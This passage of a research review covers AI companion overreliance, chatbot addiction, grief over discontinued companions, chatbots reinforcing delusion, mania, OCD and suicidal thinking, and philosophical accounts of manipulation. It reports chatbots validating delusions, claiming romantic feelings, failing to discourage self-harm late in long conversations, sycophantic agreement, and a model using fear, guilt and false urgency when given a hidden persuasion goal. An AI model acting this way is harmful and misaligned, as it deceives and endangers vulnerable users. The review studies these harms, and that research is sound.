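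The detectors would probably do worse in ordinary use. In the tests, one message in five contained the target behaviour, whereas users handed over an important judgement in only 0.7% of their messages. If a detector caught 93% of those messages and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, about three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms. The scores in the table are also somewhat optimistic because they are the best from many combinations of model and prompt.

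The sample limits the study more than the detectors do. Only 167 of the 303 users in the original survey agreed to donate chats, and those with the most troubling conversations may have been less willing, so the study cannot show how common overreliance is among companion users. It also has no outcome data, such as whether donors were sleeping, working or seeing friends. It could therefore identify harm only when it appeared in the chats, and it cannot show whether the behaviours cause or even predict harm. Among the 63 donors whose chats had usable dates, the median history covered only about two and a half hours, far too little time to show someone repeatedly trying and failing to quit.

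### OpenAI's narrower definition

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses "emotional reliance" for something closer to what Nguyen and colleagues call overreliance. Its example of a concerning pattern is a user who seems attached only to the model, to the detriment of their relationships with people, their well-being or their duties. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond by encouraging human contact. Its sample reply to someone who prefers talking to AI describes ChatGPT as adding to what people offer, and includes a question about what makes these conversations feel easier.

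OpenAI's example includes harm to the user, so it is less likely to cover harmless affection. That partly explains why the company's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users is so far below 63.2%, though the populations also differ. But researchers cannot use a definition that includes harm to find out whether reliance causes harm. Nguyen and colleagues' separate lists are better for that purpose, even if their list of behaviours is too broad. OpenAI's example also leaves out people who keep their friends and jobs but stop thinking for themselves.

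### Three hard cases

A housebound widower might talk to an AI companion every day and be content. He relies on it and is probably attached to it, but whether he is overreliant depends on what he does when he has an alternative. If he happily ends the chat when his daughter visits, his reliance is not compulsive or exclusive in any worrying sense, because his circumstances are what keep other people away. If he starts asking her not to come, he may have become overreliant.

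Some evidence suggests that attachment like the widower's can accompany a good life. Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, surveyed 612 users in mainland China. More attached users were less lonely and reported higher well-being, and both were associated with more social activity offline. But this was a single survey, so people who are doing well may simply form happier attachments. Nguyen and colleagues warn that labeling someone overreliant can impose another person's view of how people ought to seek support, especially on those with few other options. The widower's own contentment should count for a lot.

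The second person is a teenager who hides their chatbot use and stops seeing friends. The secrecy alone is weak evidence of overreliance. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky et al., 2025) cites earlier research showing that teenagers rarely tell their families about chatbot use. Losing friends is much more serious, and it fits both the idea of exclusivity and OpenAI's example. But bullying or depression could have driven the teenager away from friends and towards the chatbot. If so, taking away the chatbot would remove a comfort without addressing the cause. An adult should find out whether the chatbot use or the withdrawal from friends came first, and should act in either case.

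Software could also easily miss this case. The teenager may never mention friends to the chatbot, and none of Nguyen and colleagues' detectors recognised a user who felt less need for other people. Parents may notice the empty weekends without knowing about the companion.

Finally, a user who asks the chatbot to make every decision is losing autonomy. OpenAI's example and a model of addiction don't fit her well, because she may be cheerful, sociable and free of any craving to chat. Nguyen and colleagues describe a man who asked a chatbot named Psychologist whether to go on living his life as he had been, and a woman who told her companion that she would hold it responsible if her break-up went badly.

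People can take advice without losing autonomy, as they do when they reasonably defer to doctors and lawyers. Letting a chatbot decide whether to leave a partner is more serious than letting it choose dinner. It also matters whether a user ever rejects the chatbot's advice and can still make decisions when it is unavailable. In the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, people who delegated thinking to AI tended to show weaker skills, and some performed worse without it. Most of those studies concerned students and their work, so they are only indirect evidence about personal decisions.

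### The addiction debate

Many researchers who see addiction in heavy chatbot use rely on a six-component model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. In this model, an addictive activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience) and alters their mood. The person needs more of it for the same effect (tolerance), feels bad without it (withdrawal), lets it interfere with the rest of life (conflict) and fails to cut down (relapse).

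In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about people's own addictive chatbot use. Of the 197 that described symptoms, 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse and 19% withdrawal. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app and said only chatting relieved the stress. Shen and colleagues attribute addictive use to chatbots' ability to give users exactly what they want with almost no effort.

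Shen and colleagues also found that people get hooked on different things. The main attraction was role-play in fictional worlds in 125 cases, an emotional bond in 86, and an endless chain of questions in 13. Nguyen and colleagues removed pure role-play from their data because a character's words don't necessarily reflect the user's feelings. This was sensible, but it probably excluded many people with the most common problem in Shen and colleagues' sample. Shen and colleagues suggest that substitute activities may work better as a treatment for people hooked on role-play than for the others.

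Teenagers describe similar experiences. Namvarpour and colleagues studied 318 posts from a Character.AI forum by users who said they were 13 to 17. Many had started using the chatbots for support or creative play and later reported lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. They also described tolerance, which is not among the symptoms that Shen and colleagues list.

Some clinicians find the addiction model useful. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old woman whose chatbot use grew over several months from occasional to several hours a day, often late at night. She slept badly and withdrew from her husband before becoming seriously ill. Treuer and Incze argue that constant availability and instant personal feedback can reinforce use, much as in other behavioural addictions. They also acknowledge that emerging illness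 may drive people to chatbots, and that many users benefit.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, argue that researchers are treating ordinary behaviour as an illness. At least four questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction" already exist, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. In their view, the addiction label requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and functional impairment, which the research does not provide. They worry about needless treatment and excessive regulation.

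Their objection is strongest when the supposed symptoms are also signs of attachment. Someone who has just fallen in love thinks about the other person constantly, feels better in their company, wants more and more time with them, misses them when they are away and neglects other things. That covers most of Griffiths' components, but falling in love isn't considered a disorder. A questionnaire that adds up such answers could class the contented widower as an addict. Impaired control and serious damage to daily life distinguish addiction from love much better, so they should count most.

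The Reddit studies answer part of the objection by showing that some people describe losing control and suffering for it. But both teams searched for posts about addiction or similar problems, and no clinician examined the people who wrote them. The studies therefore cannot show how many users are affected, or whether their problem is a separate disorder rather than, say, depression or an older habit of compulsive daydreaming. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviews this research without proposing a formal diagnosis, which seems right for now. Clinical interviews with heavy users, repeated over a year or more, would do more to settle the question than another questionnaire.

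### When a companion changes or disappears

Even a user with no sign of addiction can suffer when a company alters or closes a companion. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that after Replika's makers removed erotic role-play, users could mourn a companion they were still able to talk to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users described losing the older model as losing a friend.

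Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, compiled 30 disruptions to AI companionship on 19 platforms. Companies withdrew a service, character or model in 11 cases. In others they changed the underlying model, restricted what users could discuss or limited how much they could chat. For 19 of these disruptions, the researchers analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each one to 14 days after, using unrelated forums to adjust for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately, as did the emotional intensity of grief-related language. Several of these reactions were stronger when users lost a feature that had sustained the relationship.

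These results show that communities react badly, but they are weaker evidence about individuals, because software classified the posts and upset users may have posted more than others. Do and colleagues included a disruption only if users lost their companion completely or negative reactions to it were already on record. Their average therefore describes changes that upset people, not product updates in general. The two weeks of data also cannot show how long the distress lasts.

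Grief over losing an AI companion is weak evidence of overreliance, though it is good evidence of attachment. People mourn friends and pets without having depended on them in an unhealthy way. Nguyen and colleagues' taxonomy includes fear or grief about losing the AI as one of its 14 behaviours, which risks treating a normal reaction to loss as a warning sign. It would be better evidence of overreliance if a user could no longer calm down, work or make decisions once the companion had gone.

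The distress is still a harm, whether or not the user was overreliant. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez et al., 2026), a review of 14 studies, identifies two features that can make this grief harder to resolve. A companion may still answer under the same name but seem like someone else, so the user cannot tell whether to mourn it. Other people may dismiss the grief because the companion was only software. Knox and colleagues treat a companion's vulnerability to being shut down as a potentially harmful trait of the product. For the widower, closure of the app may be a bigger risk than the way he uses it.

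Attempts to protect users can cause this harm too. Half of the disruptions that Do and colleagues studied happened for safety, legal or regulatory reasons, including Character.AI's decision in 2025 to bar under-18s from open-ended chat. Continued access may be worse for some teenagers, so such restrictions can still be justified, but the potential harm is a reason to plan how access ends. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues cite, advance warning reduced feelings of loss, particularly among more attached users.

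Few companies have taken much care over how their chatbots end. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no platform had deliberately designed an ending. In 20 of Do and colleagues' 30 cases, the company gave no adequate notice, and in 22 it offered no practical help with the transition. The companion app Soulmate gave users about a week's warning before it shut down, but no practical help. Inflection, by contrast, let users of its assistant Pi export their conversations when the company turned to business customers.

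## How supportive replies can reinforce delusion, mania and despair

Suppose two people tell a chatbot that their colleagues go quiet whenever they walk into the room. The chatbot tells both that anyone would find this upsetting and that they are right to take it seriously. One, who is shy and new to the job, feels less foolish and asks a colleague what is going on. The other has hardly slept for a week and suspects that his colleagues are monitoring him, so he takes the reply as confirmation.

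*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop" for a pattern in which replies that would be supportive in many conversations repeatedly feed the thoughts or habits that keep a user's condition going. These differ between conditions. Someone with psychosis may find threat or hidden meaning in neutral events, someone in a manic state already has too much confidence and urgency, and a depressed person may be looking for agreement that nothing will help. The same reply can therefore be harmless to one person and harmful to another, and the chatbot often has little information about who is reading it.

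### A loop in psychosis

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It often involves delusions, which are beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. Before delusions form, ordinary events may start to seem full of personal meaning.

A student in this state might keep noticing the number 417 and ask a chatbot what it could mean. The chatbot explains that people tend to notice what they are looking for, but it also calls the question fascinating and offers some symbolic meanings. He ignores the explanation and answers that the number appears whenever he thinks about his thesis. The chatbot praises him for spotting the pattern and asks what it might point to. By his third message he is calling the number a signal, and the chatbot helps him work out who could be sending it. He then mentions that his sister thinks he is unwell. A sympathetic reply about how lonely it is to be misunderstood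 may do the most damage, because it could distance him from the person most likely to talk him out of the belief. That night he stays up to decode more numbers, and the lost sleep makes him worse.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) divides this kind of decline into four phases. In its simulated conversations, the user starts to look for patterns and voice early delusional ideas at turns 4 to 6. At turns 7 to 9, the user becomes more convinced of these ideas, withdraws from other people and treats the chatbot as their only confidant. Real cases usually take far longer to develop.

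None of the replies to the student is outrageous, and a friend might have said most of the same things. But a friend would probably also have got bored with the number, noticed that he looked exhausted or rung his sister. A safer chatbot could take his fear seriously without agreeing that anyone was sending signals, ask how he had been sleeping, and encourage him to listen to his sister.

### A loop in obsessive-compulsive disorder

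In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), intrusive thoughts cause intense doubt, and the person tries to get rid of it by checking, repeating or asking for reassurance. A chatbot can harm someone with OCD even if every answer it gives is correct.

A woman drives home, remembers a bump in the road and fears she hit someone. She asks a chatbot whether she would have noticed. It says she almost certainly would have, and her anxiety drops. Twenty minutes later she remembers that the radio was on, so she asks again and gets the same reassurance. Next she asks how likely it is that she hit someone without noticing. The chatbot says the chance is tiny but not zero. She starts to worry about the "not zero", adds another detail and asks again.

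When someone with OCD repeatedly asks a chatbot for reassurance, each answer brings relief, so they learn to keep asking. They never find out that the doubt would have faded without an answer. A spouse might lose patience after the fifth question, but the chatbot will answer the fiftieth as warmly as the first. Therapists who treat OCD usually help patients resist the urge to seek reassurance. A chatbot could do something similar by pointing out the pattern and declining to offer more certainty. That would be a poor reply to someone with one sensible question, so the chatbot has to consider the whole conversation.

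### What SIM-VAIL found

To look for such loops systematically, Weilnhammer and colleagues built SIM-VAIL, in which one language model plays a vulnerable user, another is the chatbot under test, and a third scores the chatbot's behaviour. The simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment. It also had one of six intents:

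- to have a belief validated
- to get permission for, or help with, a risky action
- to get reassurance or avoid something feared
- to become close to the chatbot and depend on it
- to play down symptoms or danger
- to glorify suffering or an extreme mental state.

The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times against each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation lasted at most ten turns and ended early if the model simulating the user classified the chatbot's behaviour as a clinically relevant failure. The main score ran from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful).

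Harm scores were highest for psychosis and mania, intermediate for depression and insecure attachment, and lowest for OCD. Glorification, dependence and risky plans drew the most harmful replies, and requests for reassurance drew the least harmful. The low scores for OCD may mean that these chatbots handled it well. But a reassuring answer looks harmless to anyone scoring it, so the test may be less sensitive to harm from reassurance.

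Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six intents. The chatbots behaved significantly better with these users, which suggests that the vulnerable users' symptoms contributed to the worse behavior.

Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. Some of this increase comes from the test's design, because the simulated user planned its messages to provoke a failure and the conversation could stop once it succeeded. A second experiment gives better evidence that one bad reply leads to another. The researchers took the first reply to score 7 or more in a conversation, replaced it with a calmer one, and let the conversation continue. They compared this with an unedited copy. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning in the edited version, and a difference was still detectable over five turns.

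The nine chatbots' scores varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, close to the best possible score, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came next at 3.02. xAI's Grok 4 did worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude models played both the user and the judge, which might have favoured Claude, but Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 1.9 when GPT-5 played both roles instead.

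These scores do not measure how often real people receive harmful replies. The users were simulated and adversarial, although clinicians found most exchanges plausible. The researchers also tested the underlying models without the memory and extra safeguards that a consumer product may have. Newer models have superseded all nine.

### Have newer models improved?

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested several later models on 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to chatbots. Each model answered the user's messages in place of the original chatbot, and another model checked the answers for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming romantic feelings.

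OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviours in 15.6% of the replies tested for them, compared with 50.3% for the older GPT-4o. The rate in the original replies was 86.2%, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers had selected excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly. Progress was uneven. A version of Grok 4.20 that did not reason before answering still showed delusion-related behaviours in about 70% of replies. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship-building behaviours, such as expressing romantic affinity, about twice as often as the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%).

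Every 100 additional messages of conversation history still raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. Many chatbot safety tests use a single message or a short exchange, so they probably make a model look safer than it is for someone who has been talking to it for months. However, these excerpts came from only 18 people, and a newer model might never have let the conversation get to that point.

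Recognising that a user is ill is also not enough. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month, from a user whose odd experiences developed into psychosis. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never treated the messages as a possible sign of illness. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated them as one from day 21, but it kept presenting itself as the user's helper and never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the possibility of illness on day 3 and recommended stepping away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days.

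Haiku's response looks the safest, but Sterna and colleagues regard it as premature. If a chatbot labels a stressed person as ill on the third day, that person may switch to a more agreeable chatbot. The study cannot test this because the simulated user sent the next message whatever the model had said. Each model also had only one conversation, so the exact timing of its response could easily differ in another.

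The AI may have gentler options than sending the user away. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusion-related language escalated much less when the AI's replies took account of how much of that language the user was currently using.

### How sycophancy feeds the loop

The student's chatbot agreed with him partly because training on people's preferences rewards agreement. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the resulting sycophancy makes a chatbot riskier than a social media feed, because the user and the chatbot influence each other. The user's message shapes the reply, the reply shapes the user's belief, and the user then states that belief more strongly in the next message.

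A chatbot can also add new material to a delusion. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that sycophancy combines with hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods. The chatbot might agree with the student that 417 matters and also invent a historical meaning for it. Moore and colleagues found another source in the written reasoning of a Qwen model, which often justified its replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. In one case it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that it was "alive" within the narrative through the user's love. A user who already believed that the AI was conscious might well miss the distinction.

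The best-known example of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days, after acknowledging that it had made the model too agreeable. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of chatbot harm sent to a support group. In most of the reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That fits the idea that GPT-4o was unusually risky, but it is weak evidence about the update, which was available only briefly. Other changes could also have contributed to this pattern. ChatGPT gained memory across conversations that April, more people were using chatbots, and the group began collecting reports in August, when recent events were still fresh.

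Experiments give stronger evidence that sycophantic advice affects judgement. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or illegality. Sycophantic replies made participants less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, yet participants trusted and preferred these replies.

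These experiments on everyday disputes show that agreement can make people surer of themselves when they should be having doubts. The same process could plausibly strengthen an emerging delusion. But being wrong about an argument with a friend is very different from being psychotic, and nobody could ethically run the equivalent experiment on people who are becoming ill.

### Mania and suicidal crisis

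Mania involves high energy, inflated confidence and little need for sleep, so encouragement can be dangerous even when the person has no delusions. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock. The company warned that ChatGPT might respond with curiosity and subtly reinforce this belief. It was working on an update so that ChatGPT would instead explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest.

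When a user is depressed, a chatbot may accept their hopelessness along with their pain. Telling someone that their exhaustion makes sense is kind, but agreeing that nothing will ever change, or that other people would be better off without them, endorses a symptom. A good reply acknowledges the suffering, leaves open the possibility that things will change, and helps the person reach someone who can be with them.

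OpenAI says ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. The company admitted that in long conversations the model may respond correctly at first but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its training. Moore and colleagues found that the problem persisted. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% once the researchers included 350 earlier messages. Companions could therefore be giving their least reliable replies to people who have talked to them for months and may trust them most.

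Many people may be exposed to these risks. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not show how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed. Chatbots probably help some people in crisis. Maurich Novelli and colleagues cite a study in which Replika users reported that the app had eased their suicidal thoughts. Others have died after long exchanges with chatbots, and some of their families have sued. Neither group's experience shows what would have happened without the chatbot.

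### What doctors know about "AI psychosis"

"AI psychosis" is a popular label for psychotic symptoms that begin or get worse during intensive chatbot use. No diagnosis by that name exists. The label is also too broad, because the reported cases mostly involve delusions and rarely hallucinations.

Published cases tend to have several possible explanations. Pierre and colleagues, in *You're Not Crazy* (2025), describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who had gone a long time without sleep and was taking a stimulant and an antidepressant. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report on a 19-year-old man who believed that online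 media were sending him coded messages. After six weeks of treatment, he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with an AI. The chatbot may have been hindering his recovery, or he may have turned to it because he was still ill.

Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports of harm. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 of them, most often grandiose ones, and nearly half of the 102 involved a belief that the AI was conscious. Chatbots had clearly validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102. Many accounts were brief and may have left validation out, but the figure is a reason not to assume that a sycophantic chatbot contributed to every case. The people who reported harm had chosen to do so, and nobody checked their accounts against medical records.

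Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 patients (0.013%) with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use appeared to have made their psychosis worse. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, and delusions were the main problem for 11, or about 0.02% of all the patients. The Danish researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or for company.

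Both percentages are probably too low, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and a search can find only what somebody wrote down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, believes it found only a small part of the problem. He advises people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious with chatbots. That seems sensible even without proof of causation, particularly during an episode or when someone is losing sleep.

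### Cause, trigger, amplifier or coincidence

A chatbot might cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, trigger an illness that was already likely, worsen one that had already started, or make no difference. The same chat log could fit all four possibilities, because they differ in what would have happened without the chatbot.

In *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (Harvard University, 2026), the psychiatrist John Torous describes a scheme he developed with two colleagues to sort cases by the AI's role. Bergson and colleagues applied the scheme to their 28 patients.

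| Role of the AI | What it means | Vanderbilt patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off psychosis in someone with no history of it | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms that already exist | 18 |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user over time | 0 |
| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | 6 |
| None of these | | 1 |

The catalyst category combines two of the possibilities. Someone with no history of psychosis may have been close to a first episode anyway, and medical notes rarely show whether they were. Torous considers true catalyst cases very rare. When the news reports began, he expected a wave of patients at his clinic, but it never came. This is good evidence against a large epidemic, but one clinic could easily miss a small increase.

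A delusion about a chatbot is the weakest sign that the chatbot influenced the person. People had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots, and few would conclude that television causes psychosis. Torous gives the example of someone developing schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. He also notes that a television, unlike a chatbot, does not answer when a viewer talks to it.

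Some cases must be coincidence because so many people use chatbots. If one person in 5,000 has a first episode of psychosis each year, then 160,000 of 800 million users would have one even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would have talked to a chatbot about their strange new ideas, and some would have had those ideas validated.

The best hint that chatbots do more than this comes from people in the early stages of illness. At Vanderbilt, 61% of the patients whose chatbot use seemed to worsen their psychosis were in a first episode, compared with 18% of psychotic patients who used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. Beliefs may be easier to influence before they become fixed. But clinicians probably also ask more questions during a first episode and are more likely to write down anything unusual in the patient's life.

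Of the four explanations, amplification seems the most likely for most of the cases that chatbots affected at all. It fits the records and the simulations, and it requires only that agreement strengthens an existing belief. The evidence for chatbots as an independent cause is much weaker.

Doctors also disagree about whether the condition should have its own diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that a separate diagnosis could help clinicians spot cases, give researchers shared criteria and push developers to act. They also warn that it could treat a collection of anecdotes as a disease, build an unproven cause into its name, and distract from other harms such as suicidal crises. Existing diagnoses may be adequate, because a doctor can record chatbot use as something that set off or prolonged an episode. This would bring most of the benefits without presupposing a cause.

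### What nobody has measured

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 articles on the subject, only seven of which focused on AI psychosis. Six of those were theoretical, and the seventh tested chatbots on scripted prompts. The Vanderbilt study appeared after the review, so the evidence is now somewhat better.

To estimate the total harm, researchers would need to know how often chatbots give bad replies to vulnerable people, how often those replies influence them, and how much worse they become as a result. Most research so far concerns only the replies. Of the 29 studies on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested them with prepared scenarios, and only two examined patients' actual interactions with a chatbot. Diel and colleagues found no research on how sycophancy affects users' symptoms. They point out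 that some people may notice a bad reply and ignore it.

Outside psychosis, it is also unclear whether chatbot use causes distress or results from it. Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents who were surveyed twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The average teenager in the study may therefore have been using chatbots to cope with existing distress.

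Bergson and colleagues recommend studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs. These studies could show whether a belief hardened before or after the chatbot endorsed it. They would also need a comparison group of similar patients who do not use chatbots, since psychosis often gets worse on its own.

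## Where legitimate influence ends and manipulation begins

A chatbot that strengthens a person's delusion harms them but does not necessarily manipulate them. A worried friend could have the same effect by saying the wrong thing. People can also manipulate someone into a choice that turns out well, so manipulation must depend at least partly on how an influence works. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, so they can also disagree about whether a comforting message from an AI companion is manipulation or ordinary kindness.

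### Persuasion, pressure and the ground between them

Suppose a woman wants her brother to see a doctor about his chest pain. She could try to influence him in several ways.

| Kind of influence | How it works | What the sister might do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers reasons and evidence that he can assess | Explains that chest pain during exercise can be a sign of heart disease |
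| Emotional appeal | Arouses a feeling to affect his choice | Reminds him that their father ignored the same pain and died |
| Nudge | Changes how the choice is presented but leaves his options open | Books an appointment that he is free to cancel |
| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | Tells him that his employer requires a check-up |
| Coercion | Leaves him only one acceptable option | Threatens to evict him from the flat she owns |
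| Manipulation | Works by a route other than his own sound judgement | Sulks until he gives in |

These categories overlap. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, as do many philosophers. An emotional appeal can be honest or manipulative.

Nudges are the most disputed category. A nutrition label gives people information and does not seem manipulative. A cafeteria that puts salad at eye level may be manipulating its customers, because most will not notice why they chose it. Some defenders of nudges reply that the cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) responds with the example of a crowded train. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a man to bump a rival job applicant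 out of the door. Similarly, every chatbot reply has some tone, but that does not excuse a company for choosing a tone because it makes users reluctant to leave.

### Why an emotional appeal can be legitimate

Emotions often help people judge well. The philosopher Robert Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that they make important facts stand out, as fear does when a tornado is approaching. The sister's story about their father may frighten her brother, but if he is in real danger, fear may help him take it seriously. Similarly, Noggle argues that describing starving children vividly can help a listener give their suffering its proper weight.

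Even a reasonable fear can distort a decision that has nothing to do with it. In another of Noggle's examples, Jill is reasonably worried about losing her job. Her partner Jack brings this up while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, so that she will be too anxious to argue.

Manipulation is hard to measure by counting emotional appeals, because a frightening statement about a dangerous policy may be fair. Someone still has to check whether the facts justify the fear. Akbulut and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro argue for or against policies with participants, and used another model to look for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. When the researchers told Gemini to use such tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8% of its replies still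 contained one or more. Giving a model the goal of changing someone's mind therefore seems to be enough to produce some of these tactics.

Using more of these tactics did not consistently make the model more successful either. In the study's health experiments, the model given only a hidden goal was worse than a set of information cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

### Five accounts of manipulation

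The best-known account in technology ethics, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), defines manipulation as hidden influence. In this view, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if its target is unaware of it and could not easily find out. Covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, since people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them. Victims of manipulation tend to find out later, if at all, and then feel played.

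The account is strongest for targeted advertising. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal documents about Facebook's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements. If a company did target advertisements this way, a girl who saw a diet advertisement when she felt worthless would not know why it had appeared then, so she could not take the targeting into account.

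Open guilt trips are a serious problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk borrows a case from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike considers dangerous. All weekend he keeps telling her how frightened her parents will be while she is away. Janice feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike seems to be manipulating her, although his tactic is obvious.

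Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has usually tried to hide the tactic and failed. Once people know about an influence, they can take it into account when they decide. But Janice could understand what her father was doing and still feel too guilty to go. Klenk adds that on this account a car salesman's trick stops being manipulation as soon as the customer sees through it, even though the salesman's behavior hasn't changed. This account could also encourage governments to teach the public to spot tricks when they should be stopping companies from using them.

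These objections seem to rule out secrecy as a requirement for manipulation. Secrecy is still a good warning sign, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) recommends treating it as one while watching for exceptions such as guilt trips.

Other philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest case would be a subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking about it, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. But Janice does think about her decision. So do most people whom a chatbot influences, because they have to keep reading and replying during a conversation.

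A looser version counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". But if every non-rational influence did this, graphic warnings about smoking and dressing smartly for a first date would both be manipulative. Massimo Renzo has proposed a more careful version, in which a manipulator uses people's ability to reason to make them respond badly to their own reasons. This fits Janice's case better, but it requires a view about which of her reasons matter.

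Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. He compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what people think they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, uses hints, misleading evidence and jealousy to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful.

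The account also explains why the same technique can be therapy in one case and manipulation in another. A psychologist may use conditioning to help a patient want what the patient already believes is best. According to a well-known story, students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner manipulated him by using conditioning to make him lecture from the hallway.

Noggle defines the ideal settings by what the influencer believes is ideal for the other person. This makes manipulation similar to lying, since someone who sincerely says something false is not a liar. But it also means that sincere people cannot act manipulatively. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, though the racist deserves severe criticism for other reasons.

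Janice's father, Mike, is a more awkward case. He sincerely thinks that she ought to feel extremely guilty, so on Noggle's account he is not manipulating her. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which would make Mike manipulative if Janice's guilt was in fact excessive. This standard also seems better for chatbots, because it is unclear whether a chatbot has any view about how a user ought to feel.

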